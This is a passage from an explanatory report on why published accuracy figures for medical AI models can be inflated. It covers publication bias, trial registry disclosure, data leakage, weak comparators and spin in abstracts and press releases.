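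The direction of the asymmetry doesn't fit that conclusion well. If small studies with poor results had gone unpublished, the remaining small studies would have unusually high AUCs. But the test statistic was negative (t = −9.59), which suggests that the less precise studies had lower AUCs.

This may be partly because the precision of an AUC depends on the AUC itself. For a study of 50 ill and 50 well people, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 if the AUC is 0.70, but only about 0.02 if it is 0.95. A study with a high AUC sits higher on the plot even if it has no more patients, so the dots will lean to one side even when every study has been published.

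Real differences between studies can also tilt the plot if they correlate with precision. The models for one type of operation had a combined AUC of 0.93, while those for other operations mostly had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.86. If studies of the first operation were also more precise, that alone would tilt the plot.

Tian and colleagues may well be right that 0.86 is too high, since they judged 18 of the 20 studies to be at high risk of bias. But the funnel plot isn't good evidence that missing studies inflated it.

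Whether a test for publication bias finds asymmetry can also depend on the measure used. *Machine learning prediction of motor function in chronic stroke patients* found no sign of asymmetry in the models' C-statistics, which are equivalent to AUCs for yes-or-no outcomes (p = 0.47 in the training data). When the same review used counts of correct and incorrect predictions, it did find asymmetry in the training data (p = 0.01).

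Correcting for a lopsided plot may change the overall result only slightly. *Machine Learning in Assessing Intraoperative Blood Loss* found asymmetry and corrected for it with a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies to make the plot symmetrical. The correlation between the programs' estimates and the best available measurements fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. The correction is a guess, because it assumes that missing studies caused the asymmetry.

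### Counting studies that started but never reported

A more direct approach is to start with a list of studies that researchers ran and check which ones reported results. A *trial registry* provides such a list. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, is a public database where researchers describe a study and its planned outcomes and can later post the results.

In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (2025), Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues identified 316 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished before 2021. They searched the registry and journal articles for results released within three years of each study's end.

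| Type of study | Finished before 2021 | Disclosed results within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All registered AI studies | 316 | 65 (20.6%) |
| Trials of any kind | 136 | 41 (30.1%) |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 27 (36.5%) |

Almost four in five studies, and nearly two in three randomised trials, had disclosed nothing. The share of studies that led to a journal article within three years of finishing rose from 9% for those that finished in 2018 to 22% for those that finished in 2020.

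Among all 357 completed trials, 31% of those with more than 1,000 participants were published in a journal, compared with 17% of smaller ones. This fits the idea that large trials get published mostly regardless of their results. Among observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without intervening, larger ones were slightly less likely to be published.

These percentages are approximate. Maru and colleagues searched for each study's registration number in the titles, abstracts and registration fields of articles. They would have missed an article that gave the number only in its main text, or one without a term such as "machine learning" in its title, abstract or keywords. They argue that such misses should be rare, because medical editors recommend putting the number at the end of the abstract. But not every author does this, so the true disclosure rate is probably somewhat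 higher than 20.6%.

Few of the missing results seem to appear as preprints, which researchers post online without peer review. Of 693 studies with no other disclosed results, Maru and colleagues found only eight that had been posted as preprints. They matched preprints by registration number too, so they may have missed some, since computer scientists may be less used to including one.

It is also hard to tell which studies have finished. In an earlier count, Maru, Matthias and colleagues (2024), in *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 475 of 3,106 AI studies had an "unknown" status, which usually means that nobody had updated the entry for a long time. Some of these studies may have ended, but a count of completed studies leaves them out. Registries in general are unreliable on this point. Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence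 of clinical trial status discrepancies*, compared 10,492 trials listed in both the American and European registries and found that for 16% of them, the two entries differed on whether the trial was complete.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, searched both registries for trials of AI tools. They found 3,710, of which 1,106 were complete, and only 101 had results in a registry. They also found published articles for 380 trials, which they report as 34% of the completed trials. But they had looked for articles about all 3,710 trials, so the 380 may include some that were not complete, and the share of completed trials with an article could be well below 34%.

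Some teams also seem to have registered their studies late. Of the articles that He and colleagues found, 181 appeared within a year of the trial's start, which suggests that some teams registered only because a journal required it. Such teams are already about to publish when they register, so late registration makes disclosure rates look better than they are.

Most studies of medical AI aren't registered at all, which is the larger problem. Of 28,248 publications about AI in clinical settings, only 1,863, or 6.6%, gave a registration number. Only clinical trials have to be registered, so a team that tests a model on old scans generally doesn't need to tell anyone. If the model does badly, the team can drop it, and nobody outside will know about the test. The thought experiment about 75% accurate programs describes studies of this kind, and because there is no list of them, nobody can count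 how many went unpublished.

### Were the missing results bad?

A study can go unreported for many reasons unrelated to its results. The researcher may have changed jobs, the funding may have run out, or the company may have replaced the software with a newer version. Maru and colleagues point out that much early AI research is exploratory, and journal editors may find it less interesting whatever it shows.

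The missing results could greatly change the overall share of favourable results. Suppose that 22 of the 27 randomised trials that disclosed results, or 81%, had favourable ones. (The 22 is invented for illustration.) Across all 74 trials, the share would be 30% if the other 47 had all failed and 93% if they had all succeeded. We can't work out where in this range the true share lies just from the number of trials that haven't disclosed results.

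Evidence from drug research suggests that the missing results are probably worse on average. A review of 698 meta-analyses, cited by He and colleagues, found that unpublished drug trials typically showed smaller effects than published ones. It would be surprising if medical AI were completely different, but we can't use drug trials to work out how big the gap is for AI. To measure it, somebody would need to obtain the results of the unpublished AI studies and compare them with the published ones.

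Reviews of AI research sometimes assume that publication bias has already occurred. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, says that publication bias and related forces "almost certainly" operate there. Li, Zhang and Zong (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, are more careful, reporting that neutral or negative findings were scarce in their search. Publication bias could explain this, but negative findings would also be scarce if the systems worked well.

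Many trials in other fields also go unreported. Maru and colleagues compared the 30% reporting rate they found for AI trials with earlier counts from other fields. The rate was higher for cancer trials (61% within two years) and trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (46% within 30 months), but many of these may have had a legal duty to report, which most AI studies don't. It was closer to the AI figure for trials from American academic medical centres (36% within two years) and those approved at a Spanish hospital (31% within three years). In Germany, Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations*, found 115 articles for 376 registered studies from various fields, or about 31%.

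Publication rates are thus poor across much of medical research, and AI trials are near the bottom of the range. A reader who distrusts the AI literature because so many studies are missing should probably distrust quite a lot of other medical research too.

### When the registry and the article disagree

Results can also go missing from studies that do get published. A study by He and colleagues found 26 trials with results both in a registry and in journals. None of the 28 journal articles from those trials agreed completely with its registry entry.

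This sounds worse than it is, because any difference in the number of participants, the outcomes or the adverse events (harms recorded during the trial) counted as disagreement. The more useful figure is that 15 of the 28 articles (53.6%) reported fewer secondary outcomes than the registry did. The same share reported fewer adverse events.

The articles did better at reporting the *primary outcome*, the main result that a trial sets out to measure. Four reported more primary outcomes than the registry listed. Only two left out a primary outcome that was in the registry, so it would be wrong to say that half of AI trials hide their main result.

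Secondary outcomes may be missing for innocent reasons, since journals limit the length of articles and a team may save some results for a second paper. He and colleagues counted anything not yet published as selective reporting, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Missing adverse events are harder to excuse, because doctors need to know about harms as well as benefits. Adverse event rates could not be compared for 21 of the 28 articles because data were missing, and the rates differed in another five.

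The sample is small and unusual. He and colleagues could check only teams that had both posted their results in a registry and published them, and such teams have been more open than most. Selective reporting might be more common among other teams, but nobody can check this without both sets of results to compare.

Such disagreements are common throughout medicine. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 earlier studies and found that in the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between their registered and published primary outcomes. That review compared registered plans with published articles, whereas He and colleagues compared two sets of results, so the figures don't show whether AI trials are better or worse than others.

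According to He and colleagues, 96% of systematic reviews and meta-analyses of AI in clinical research took their evidence only from publication databases. Reviewers who rely only on these databases would not see an adverse event that a team recorded in the registry but left out of the article.

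## Selective analysis and data leakage: how a reported accuracy becomes too high

A team can publish its study, report every outcome it planned, and still give an accuracy figure that is too high. Two common reasons are selective analysis and data leakage. *Selective analysis* means analysing the data in several ways and reporting the best result. It inflates accuracy less when the test group is large, because luck then has less effect on the results. *Data leakage* means that a model learns from information it would not have about a new patient. This makes the test easier than the real task, and a larger test group may not help at all.

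### Too many scores just above 0.8

Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.77 and a team tests it on 50 ill and 50 well patients. By a standard formula, the measured AUC will exceed 0.80 by chance about one time in four. Now suppose the team builds ten equally good versions of the model and tests each one. If the chance errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one version scores above 0.80, and the best score will average about 0.84. In practice the inflation is smaller, because versions tested on the same patients tend to score too high or too low together. The effect resembles that of a publication threshold, except that a single team does the selecting.

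Researchers have a reason to aim for particular AUC values, because the labels for a model's performance usually change at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These cut-offs have no scientific basis, though, and an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 is "excellent" in some papers and "good" in others.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that researchers were aiming for round-number AUC thresholds. They searched more than 19 million abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of them. They excluded values that were confidence interval limits, counted how many of the rest fell into each interval of 0.01, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like if researchers never selected their results, but it should not jump at round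 numbers. The actual counts showed too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, and the differences amounted to thousands of results.

The pattern remained when White and colleagues kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. The limits of the confidence intervals, which authors have less reason to care about, were generally distributed more smoothly. The researchers' software made more mistakes at exactly 0.7 and 0.8, because it sometimes extracted a cut-off mentioned in the text instead of a result. These mistakes added to the counts just below each jump, so correcting them would make the jumps larger.

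White and colleagues list ways to push an AUC over a cut-off, including:

- choosing the most favourable of several datasets;
- adding patients until the AUC is high enough;
- fitting many models, perhaps hundreds, with different sets of predictors;
- trying different ways of dividing a measurement into "high" and "low";
- changing the outcome, or the method for filling in missing values;
- removing patients who don't fit the model;
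- repeating the random division into training and test patients until a lucky one turns up;
- rounding 0.79 up to 0.8.

Some of these are acceptable if the team says how many models it tried and then validates the chosen one properly.

Journals could have produced the same pattern by rejecting papers with an AUC of 0.79. White and colleagues therefore looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. They found a similar pattern, with many more AUCs just above 0.8 than just below it, which suggests that authors are responsible for much of it. This doesn't prove that authors reworked their analyses, because a team that gets 0.79 may never write up its study, which would also leave a gap below 0.8. The counts also can't identify which papers are affected, since plenty of models with an AUC of 0.81 probably perform as well as reported.

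### The same patient in training and testing

Researchers normally divide their data into a *training set*, which they use to build the model, and a *test set*, which they hold back. The simplest leak occurs when data from one patient end up in both.

An MRI scan of a brain is a stack of images called slices. Some researchers pool the slices from all their patients and divide them at random into training and test sets. If there are ten slices per person and 80% of all slices go into the training set, practically every test slice will have a similar slice from the same brain in the training set. The program can then do well by matching the test slice to that brain and repeating the patient's diagnosis.

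In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people. Three programs were 66% to 69% accurate when they divided the data by person, and 94% to 99% accurate when they divided it by slice. They then labelled the 200 people "ill" or "healthy" at random, so that the programs had nothing real to learn. Accuracy was about 50% when they divided the data by person, as it should be, but about 95% when they divided it by slice.

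Suppose a program recognises the brain in 90% of the test slices, and so labels them correctly, but has to classify the other 10% without that help. With random labels it will get half of those right, for a total of 90% + 5% = 95%. With real labels and a genuine accuracy of 67%, the total is 90% + 6.7%, or about 97%. The 90% is an assumed figure, but the totals are close to what Yagis and colleagues measured. A useless program and a moderately useful one therefore get almost the same score on this test.

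Leakage may also help explain why small studies often report higher accuracy than large ones. When Yagis and colleagues used groups of only 34 people and divided the data by person, the programs' accuracy fell to between 54% and 57%, because there was less data to learn from. Accuracy was about 99% when they divided the data by slice.

This leak can occur when researchers use a public dataset. A standard malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. *MalariaNet* (2026) reports that researchers usually divide it by cell, although every file name identifies the slide. The first version of *MalariaNet* also divided it by cell.

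In February 2026 the curator of a popular collection of brain tumour images released a new version and said it had no duplicates and no overlap between the training and test sets. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) checked it for exact, mirrored and rotated copies. They found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. Only 87 had no copy in the training set and no known patient in common with it.

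Duong and colleagues had already run tests that kept known duplicates together. When they also kept each known patient's images together and caught more duplicates, accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 percentage points. This was far less than the roughly 30-point drop in the Alzheimer's experiment, partly because the earlier tests had removed some of the leakage. Brain tumours are also probably easier to see on a scan than Alzheimer's disease, so the programs would have relied less on recognising patients.

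Testing a model on people whose data were used to train it isn't always wrong. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a program trained on a person's earlier brain recordings to interpret that person's later ones. But such a test doesn't justify claiming that a program works on new patients.

### Choosing predictors before dividing the data

A second kind of leak can occur even if no patient appears twice. Medical datasets often contain far more measurements than patients, so teams first pick the measurements that look most useful. If they use the whole dataset to make that choice, the test patients have influenced the model.

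Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tried to predict attention problems in several hundred young people from the connections between brain regions. They divided each brain into 268 regions, which gives 35,778 possible connections, and kept 5% of them as predictors. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01 when they chose the predictors using only the training set, so the model was useless, but it rose to 0.48 when they chose them using everyone, including the people in the test set.

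With so many connections, some will correlate with attention problems by coincidence in any group of a few hundred people. If researchers choose connections using only the training set, most of these coincidences won't hold among the test patients, and the model will fail the test, as it should. But if they use everyone's data, they favour coincidences that also hold among the test patients, so the test appears to confirm a pattern that was chosen partly from the test data.

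The same leak barely changed predictions of age, where the correlation was 0.80 without it and 0.83 with it. Leakage inflates results most when the real relationship is weak, which is also when a strong result would be most surprising. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Other researchers later removed this leak and found that the model had no predictive power. The journal has retracted the paper, which had 254 citations by then.

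### Predictors from the future

The third leak comes from using information that nobody has at the time of the prediction. One study of high blood pressure, for example, used blood pressure drugs as a predictor, but a patient who takes them has usually been diagnosed already.

This mistake is easy to make with hospital records. American hospitals give each stay a set of diagnostic codes, mainly for billing, and finalise them after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built models that used only these codes to predict which patients would die in hospital. The models reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98 on data from 422,534 admissions, better than published models that had used many other kinds of data from the same records. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most important.

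One model also used a code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors may record a minor injury only when a patient is doing well, so the code would be a sign of how the stay was going.

Dividing the data properly doesn't prevent this leak. Ramadan and colleagues tested their models on later admissions of patients who were not in the training set, and the AUCs were still about 0.97. Testing at another hospital probably wouldn't expose it either, if that hospital also finalises its codes after discharge.

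They then reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models from the same family of databases. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40%) had used that stay's codes, even though the codes are assigned after discharge, according to the databases' documentation. Ramadan and colleagues did not measure how much this inflated each result. Some of the codes would have inflated results only slightly, because they record conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors already know about at admission.

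### How many papers have leaks

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers in which researchers had reported leakage in their own fields. These covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, from having no test set to testing on unrepresentative patients. For instance, researchers in one autism study left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

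Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Several of the medical entries give both the number of papers that reviewers checked and the number with errors:

| Field and year of the review | Papers checked | Papers with errors | Errors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 2012 | 71 | 27 (38%) | No separate test set |
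| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 (68%) | Predictors chosen using the test set |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) | No separate test set |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related data in both sets |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 (26%) | Duplicates in both sets |
| Medicine, 2021 | 24 | 21 (88%) | Predictors chosen using the test set |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 (78%) | Illegitimate predictors |

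These shares can't be averaged into a rate for medical AI. Kapoor and Narayanan did not search systematically, and reviewers may have looked hardest where they suspected trouble. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some leaks. A paper's conclusion can also be true despite an error. In the Rosenblatt experiment on age, for example, a leak made almost no difference.

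Prestigious journals also publish papers with data leakage. In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 post on their site AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan mention a cancer paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2020. Other researchers had cited it more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

### Claims to beat earlier methods

Many papers claim that a new model is better than existing ones, which is harder to show than accuracy alone. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on the computer analysis of medical images. Some papers covered classification, such as deciding whether an image shows cancer, and others covered segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones,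 but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a statistical test. In classification, the typical difference between methods was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images.

Such a lead can mean little. Suppose a new method classifies 375 of 500 images correctly (75%), an old one classifies 370 correctly (74%), and both are right on the same 335. The images that both get right or both get wrong don't help us judge which method is better. That leaves 40 images that only the new method got right and 35 that only the old one did. This is like getting 40 heads in 75 coin tosses, which is weak evidence that the coin is biased.

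Christodoulou and colleagues used reported results to calculate the chance that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner. They assumed beforehand that each method was equally likely to be the better one. In the example, the chance is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the new method would lead by 320 to 280, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

The calculation was possible for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The chance that the method claimed to be better was not actually better exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

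Many of the claims counted in the 86% may still be true. The chance that a claim is false cannot exceed 50% in this calculation, because the new method did score higher. The papers rarely report how often two methods were right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other data, although different estimates led to similar conclusions. The calculation may also underestimate the chance of a false claim, because it accounts only for luck in the choice of test images. The true chance would be higher if a team had tried twenty versions of its method or if its data had leaked.

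### Weak comparators

Clearly outperforming another method means little if that method is a *weak comparator*, one that is too easy to beat, such as an outdated score or a simple method that nobody tried to make work well.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) describes several possible comparators for a model that diagnoses appendicitis in children. The Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms, signs and blood tests, had an AUC of about 0.74 in one group of children and did no better than an experienced surgeon. A newer risk calculator had an AUC of 0.89 among 2,089 children in eleven emergency departments. A model with an AUC of 0.85 would look like a large advance on the Alvarado score but might be worse than the calculator. Researchers would have to test the model and its comparators on the same children to find out.

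One team reported an AUC of about 0.996 for appendicitis in children, on patients outside its development data. Bašković and Pogorelić regard an AUC so close to 1 as more often a warning sign than a success. Appendicitis is hard to diagnose in children, and even the definition of a confirmed case varies between studies, so readers have reason to check for data leakage before believing the figure.

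When a model works from a table of patient data, the obvious method to compare it with is logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019), led by Christodoulou, covered 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more complex methods such as random forests and neural networks. The average difference in performance was zero in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. In the 137 at high risk, the complex methods did better on average, by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

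Leakage may account for some of that lead. This review is the clinical epidemiology review in the table above, where 48 of its 71 studies appear because of how they chose predictors. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that complex models are probably more prone to leakage because they can memorise data. In studies that predict civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

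The average difference of zero is uncertain by about 0.03 in AUC either way. Newer results are mixed. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found no significant difference between the best complex models and the best logistic regression for premature birth or small babies, but the complex models did better for stillbirth. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* (2024) found that complex models did slightly better than older risk scores for patients after a procedure to open their heart arteries, though every study was at high risk of bias.

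None of this applies to scans or written notes, where complex methods are clearly superior, as *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) acknowledges. In those cases, a fair comparison is with a doctor or another good image model.

Sometimes the best way to test a supposed innovation is to compare the model with and without it. Researchers have reported accuracies of 94% to 98.6% for brain scan models that contain a simulated quantum circuit. But most of each model is an ordinary neural network, which might do just as well alone. Duong and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary layer of similar size. The quantum version was 6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one in one set-up, and within about a point of it in another.

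### Honest mistakes and larger datasets

Most of these errors probably don't involve intent to deceive. White and colleagues note that some researchers push up an AUC while believing they are following standard practice. Kapoor and Narayanan don't take leakage as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan says his own applied work has had several failures of this kind. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about optimistic results in general. In one well-known preprint on detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, scans of the same patient were in both the training and test sets, and the authors quickly fixed the error after an outside reader noticed it.

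There is some evidence of deliberate selection in research generally. White and colleagues cite a survey of American statisticians in which 22% said that someone had asked them within the past five years to remove or alter data to better support a hypothesis, and 48% that someone had asked them to stress only the significant findings. The survey was not about medical AI, so it doesn't show how much of the excess above 0.8 is deliberate. But an AUC that is too high because of an honest mistake misleads a hospital just as much.

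Larger datasets reduce several of these problems. Luck affects the results less, so a team gains less by trying ten versions of a model. In experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, choosing predictors from the whole dataset inflated results least in the largest sample, which had nearly 8,000 children. They also found that some leaks, such as putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets, hardly mattered in large samples. A leak in how they adjusted for factors such as age and sex even made the results look worse.

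A large dataset may contain few people. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example with 600 brain recordings from only 30 people. Accuracy is 97% when the recordings are divided at random between training and test sets, and 71% when each person's recordings are kept in the same set. A large dataset also doesn't prevent leakage from predictors that would be unavailable when the prediction is made. Ramadan and colleagues used more than 400,000 admissions, and their models still learned to predict death from a code for brain death.

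## Spin, press releases and news: how a result grows on its way to the public

The public can misunderstand what a model does even when its accuracy figure is sound. In 1991 William Baxt published a test of a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 331 patients with chest pain at an emergency room in San Diego. The program detected more of the heart attacks than the physicians did, and Baxt concluded that it "may be a valuable aid". The headline in *The Wall Street Journal* was "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients". *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) compares Baxt's conclusion with the headline.

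The program did beat those doctors at spotting heart attacks, so the headline isn't false. But the headline presented the program as a competitor to doctors, whereas the paper proposed it as an aid for them.

A result usually travels from the body of a paper to its abstract, then to a press release and the news. Researchers have examined the wording at each step, but mostly in separate studies of different papers, so the percentages below can't be multiplied to show how much a typical result is exaggerated.

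### What counts as spin

*SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) defines spin as any reporting practice, conscious or not, that leads readers to misinterpret or overinterpret findings. It describes two kinds of spin in papers on prediction models. *Misleading interpretation* misstates how well the model performed. *Misleading transportability* is an unjustified claim that the model will work in routine care or for other groups of patients.

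Spin can also make a model look worse than it is. A team that tests somebody else's model may play down its performance to justify building a new one.

To check for spin, a reader first finds suspicious wording and then looks at whether the design and results support it. *SPIN-PM* gives the example of a claim that a new blood marker made a model's specificity and accuracy "remarkably greater", when both had risen only a little. "Remarkably" is spin there, but it would have been fair for a large rise.

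The second step is often impossible because the paper omits information the reader needs, such as how many other models the team built. Andaur Navarro and colleagues call such gaps "facilitators" of spin. They list seven spin practices and fourteen facilitators, and say the list is not a scoring tool.

### From the study to its abstract

Abstracts leave out most of a paper, and many readers go no further. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared doctors with deep learning, the method behind most modern image-reading software. Of the 81 abstracts, 61 were favourable to the AI: 23 described it as superior to clinicians, 13 as comparable or better, and 25 as comparable. Only two said that the AI was not superior.

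The evidence behind these abstracts was mostly weak. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, so at least 38 had both a high risk of bias and a favourable abstract. Nine studies were prospective, meaning they tested the software on new patients as they arrived, and six of those took place in a real clinic. The typical study compared the software with four experts, so a few unusually good or bad doctors could have changed the result.

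The 61 abstracts could still be accurate, since a retrospective study can correctly find that software reads a set of stored images as well as four doctors do. But readers need to be told that this is what the study tested. Only nine abstracts, and none of the 23 that claimed superiority, said that prospective trials were still needed. Even in the longer discussion sections, only 31 of the 81 papers (38%) called for further prospective work. Seven papers said that doctors could start using the software now, although only two of those had tested it prospectively in a real clinic.

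One of the two randomised trials that Nagendran and colleagues found shows why the missing caveat matters. A Chinese program for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in an earlier non-randomised study, but 87% accurate in the trial of 350 children, where senior consultants were 99% accurate. The program was faster, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it, but an abstract based on the first study alone would have misled doctors about how it compared with them.

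Studies of models that predict illness from patient data can also recommend a model for use before it has been adequately tested. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) examined 152 such studies from 2018 and 2019. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the model for daily practice, although 20 of those models had not been externally validated. To the field's credit, most abstracts made no such recommendation.

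Dhiman and colleagues looked at what drops out between the main text and the abstract in 62 studies of cancer models from 2019:

| Measure of performance | Studies with it in the main text | Studies with it in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model ranks patients (such as AUC) | 47 | 38 |
| Sensitivity, specificity or similar | 43 | 4 |
| Calibration | 11 | 3 |
| Clinical usefulness | 5 | 0 |

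Limited space explains some of this, but not why abstracts nearly always report the AUC. Dhiman and colleagues point out that the AUC is arguably easy to inflate, and that good calibration is harder to demonstrate. Of the 38 abstracts reporting a ranking measure, only half gave any indication of its uncertainty.

Their review also found many claims of superiority made without a fair comparison. In 19 studies, the authors said their model was better than previously published ones. Of the 32 studies that compared new models with earlier ones, only one tested both on the same patients. The others compared their results with figures from old papers, which came from different patients. Eleven of the 62 papers recommended using the model in clinical practice as the next step, though none of the eleven had evaluated clinical usefulness and only three had checked calibration.

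These reviews mostly cover papers from before 2020, but a newer audit suggests that authors still claim usefulness whether or not they have tested it. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, coded 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood tests. Some came from an earlier review and others from a sample of papers published between January 2025 and September 2026. None of the 177 studies had evaluated its model prospectively, but 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the newer ones claimed that the model was potentially useful to clinicians or would improve care.

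Authors made these claims about as often when they had little evidence. Among studies that had neither run the model prospectively nor calculated whether acting on its predictions would do more good than harm, 84% claimed usefulness and 86% claimed better care.

Most of these claims were hedged, and Feng's count included statements that a model "may" or "could" support decisions. Such statements are rarely false, but they give a hospital almost no information because they could be made about nearly any model. The bolder claim, that a model would improve care or outcomes, was much rarer, appearing in 4% of the older studies and an estimated 14% of the newer ones. That increase is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once Feng allowed for eligible papers missing from the main database.

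A *decision-curve analysis* uses past data to calculate the balance of good and harm at different cut-offs. The bolder claim, that a model would improve care, appeared in an estimated 32% of studies that included this analysis, compared with 6.5% of the rest. Authors seem to have treated a useful calculation as if it were evidence of a model's effect on patients.

### Does counting strong words measure spin?

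The largest count of spin in medical AI comes from Yuan and Tan (2025), in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, who examined 423 studies published in 2023. They report that:

- 71% contained strong statements, such as "clearly shows", in the body of the paper;
- 56% had abstract conclusions that focused selectively on significant results;
- 48% used qualifiers in the abstract, such as "might" or "very", that subtly suggested stronger findings than were likely warranted;
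- 24% recommended clinical use without external validation in the same study.

The 71% is the most striking of these figures but probably the least informative, because it counts "clearly shows" whether or not the results justify the phrase. The phrase may be fair if a program finds 95 of 100 tumours and radiologists find 70, but not if the program finds 72. The count also misses exaggerated claims made in sober language. "Our model can be deployed in primary care" contains no strong adjective, but it would be a serious overstatement if the team had tested the model only in a cancer centre.

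The 48% is also odd because "might" normally weakens a claim, and researchers who study press releases count it as cautious wording. The word can also imply a benefit that nobody has tested, which is presumably what Yuan and Tan had in mind, but a reader has to see the sentence to tell which meaning applies. One reviewer did most of the coding, and a second looked only at the cases where the first was unsure. Because the distinctions are so fine, another reviewer could easily have reached different totals.

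Dhiman and colleagues also searched for strong words, but counted them only where the methods and results didn't support them. They found unjustified wording in 35 of the 62 cancer studies (56%). This is a better measure of spin, though the sample is smaller and narrower. Two researchers extracted the data from each paper, but deciding what wording is justified still takes judgement.

The 24% is the most useful of Yuan and Tan's figures because whether a recommended model was validated is a matter of fact, though a team might have validated its model in an earlier paper. The 2023 review by Andaur Navarro and colleagues found a much higher rate on a similar measure, with 74 of 133 studies (56%) recommending clinical use in the main text without any external validation. The samples differ, and the definitions of a recommendation may differ too. The figures show that the practice is common,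 but not that it fell from 56% to 24% between 2019 and 2023.

Software may eventually help with the second step of the check. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a system that takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, finds the passages, figures and tables that bear on them, and estimates how far each claim exceeds that evidence. This tests for overstatement more directly than searching for a list of adjectives does. But the system compares claims only with evidence in the same paper, so if data leakage had inflated a model's accuracy to 97%, a claim of 97% accuracy would still pass.

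Strong language has also become more common in research generally, not just in AI. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from US-funded biomedical research, which found that the use of 139 promotional adjectives grew significantly between 1985 and 2020. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, which reviewed 35 reports, found the highest rates of spin in clinical trials, which medical AI is often criticised for lacking. More trials of AI would give authors better evidence, but they might still not describe it fairly.

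### What press releases add

University press offices write press releases to interest journalists in new research, usually with the scientists' help. The best-known study of these releases is *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). It and its successors concern health news in general rather than AI.

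Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and any newspaper stories that followed. They called a release exaggerated if it went further than the article by giving readers more direct advice (40% of the relevant releases did), turning a correlation into a cause (33%), or applying an animal study to humans (36%). For example, an article might report that wine drinkers have higher rates of cancer, and the release might say that wine increases the risk of cancer.

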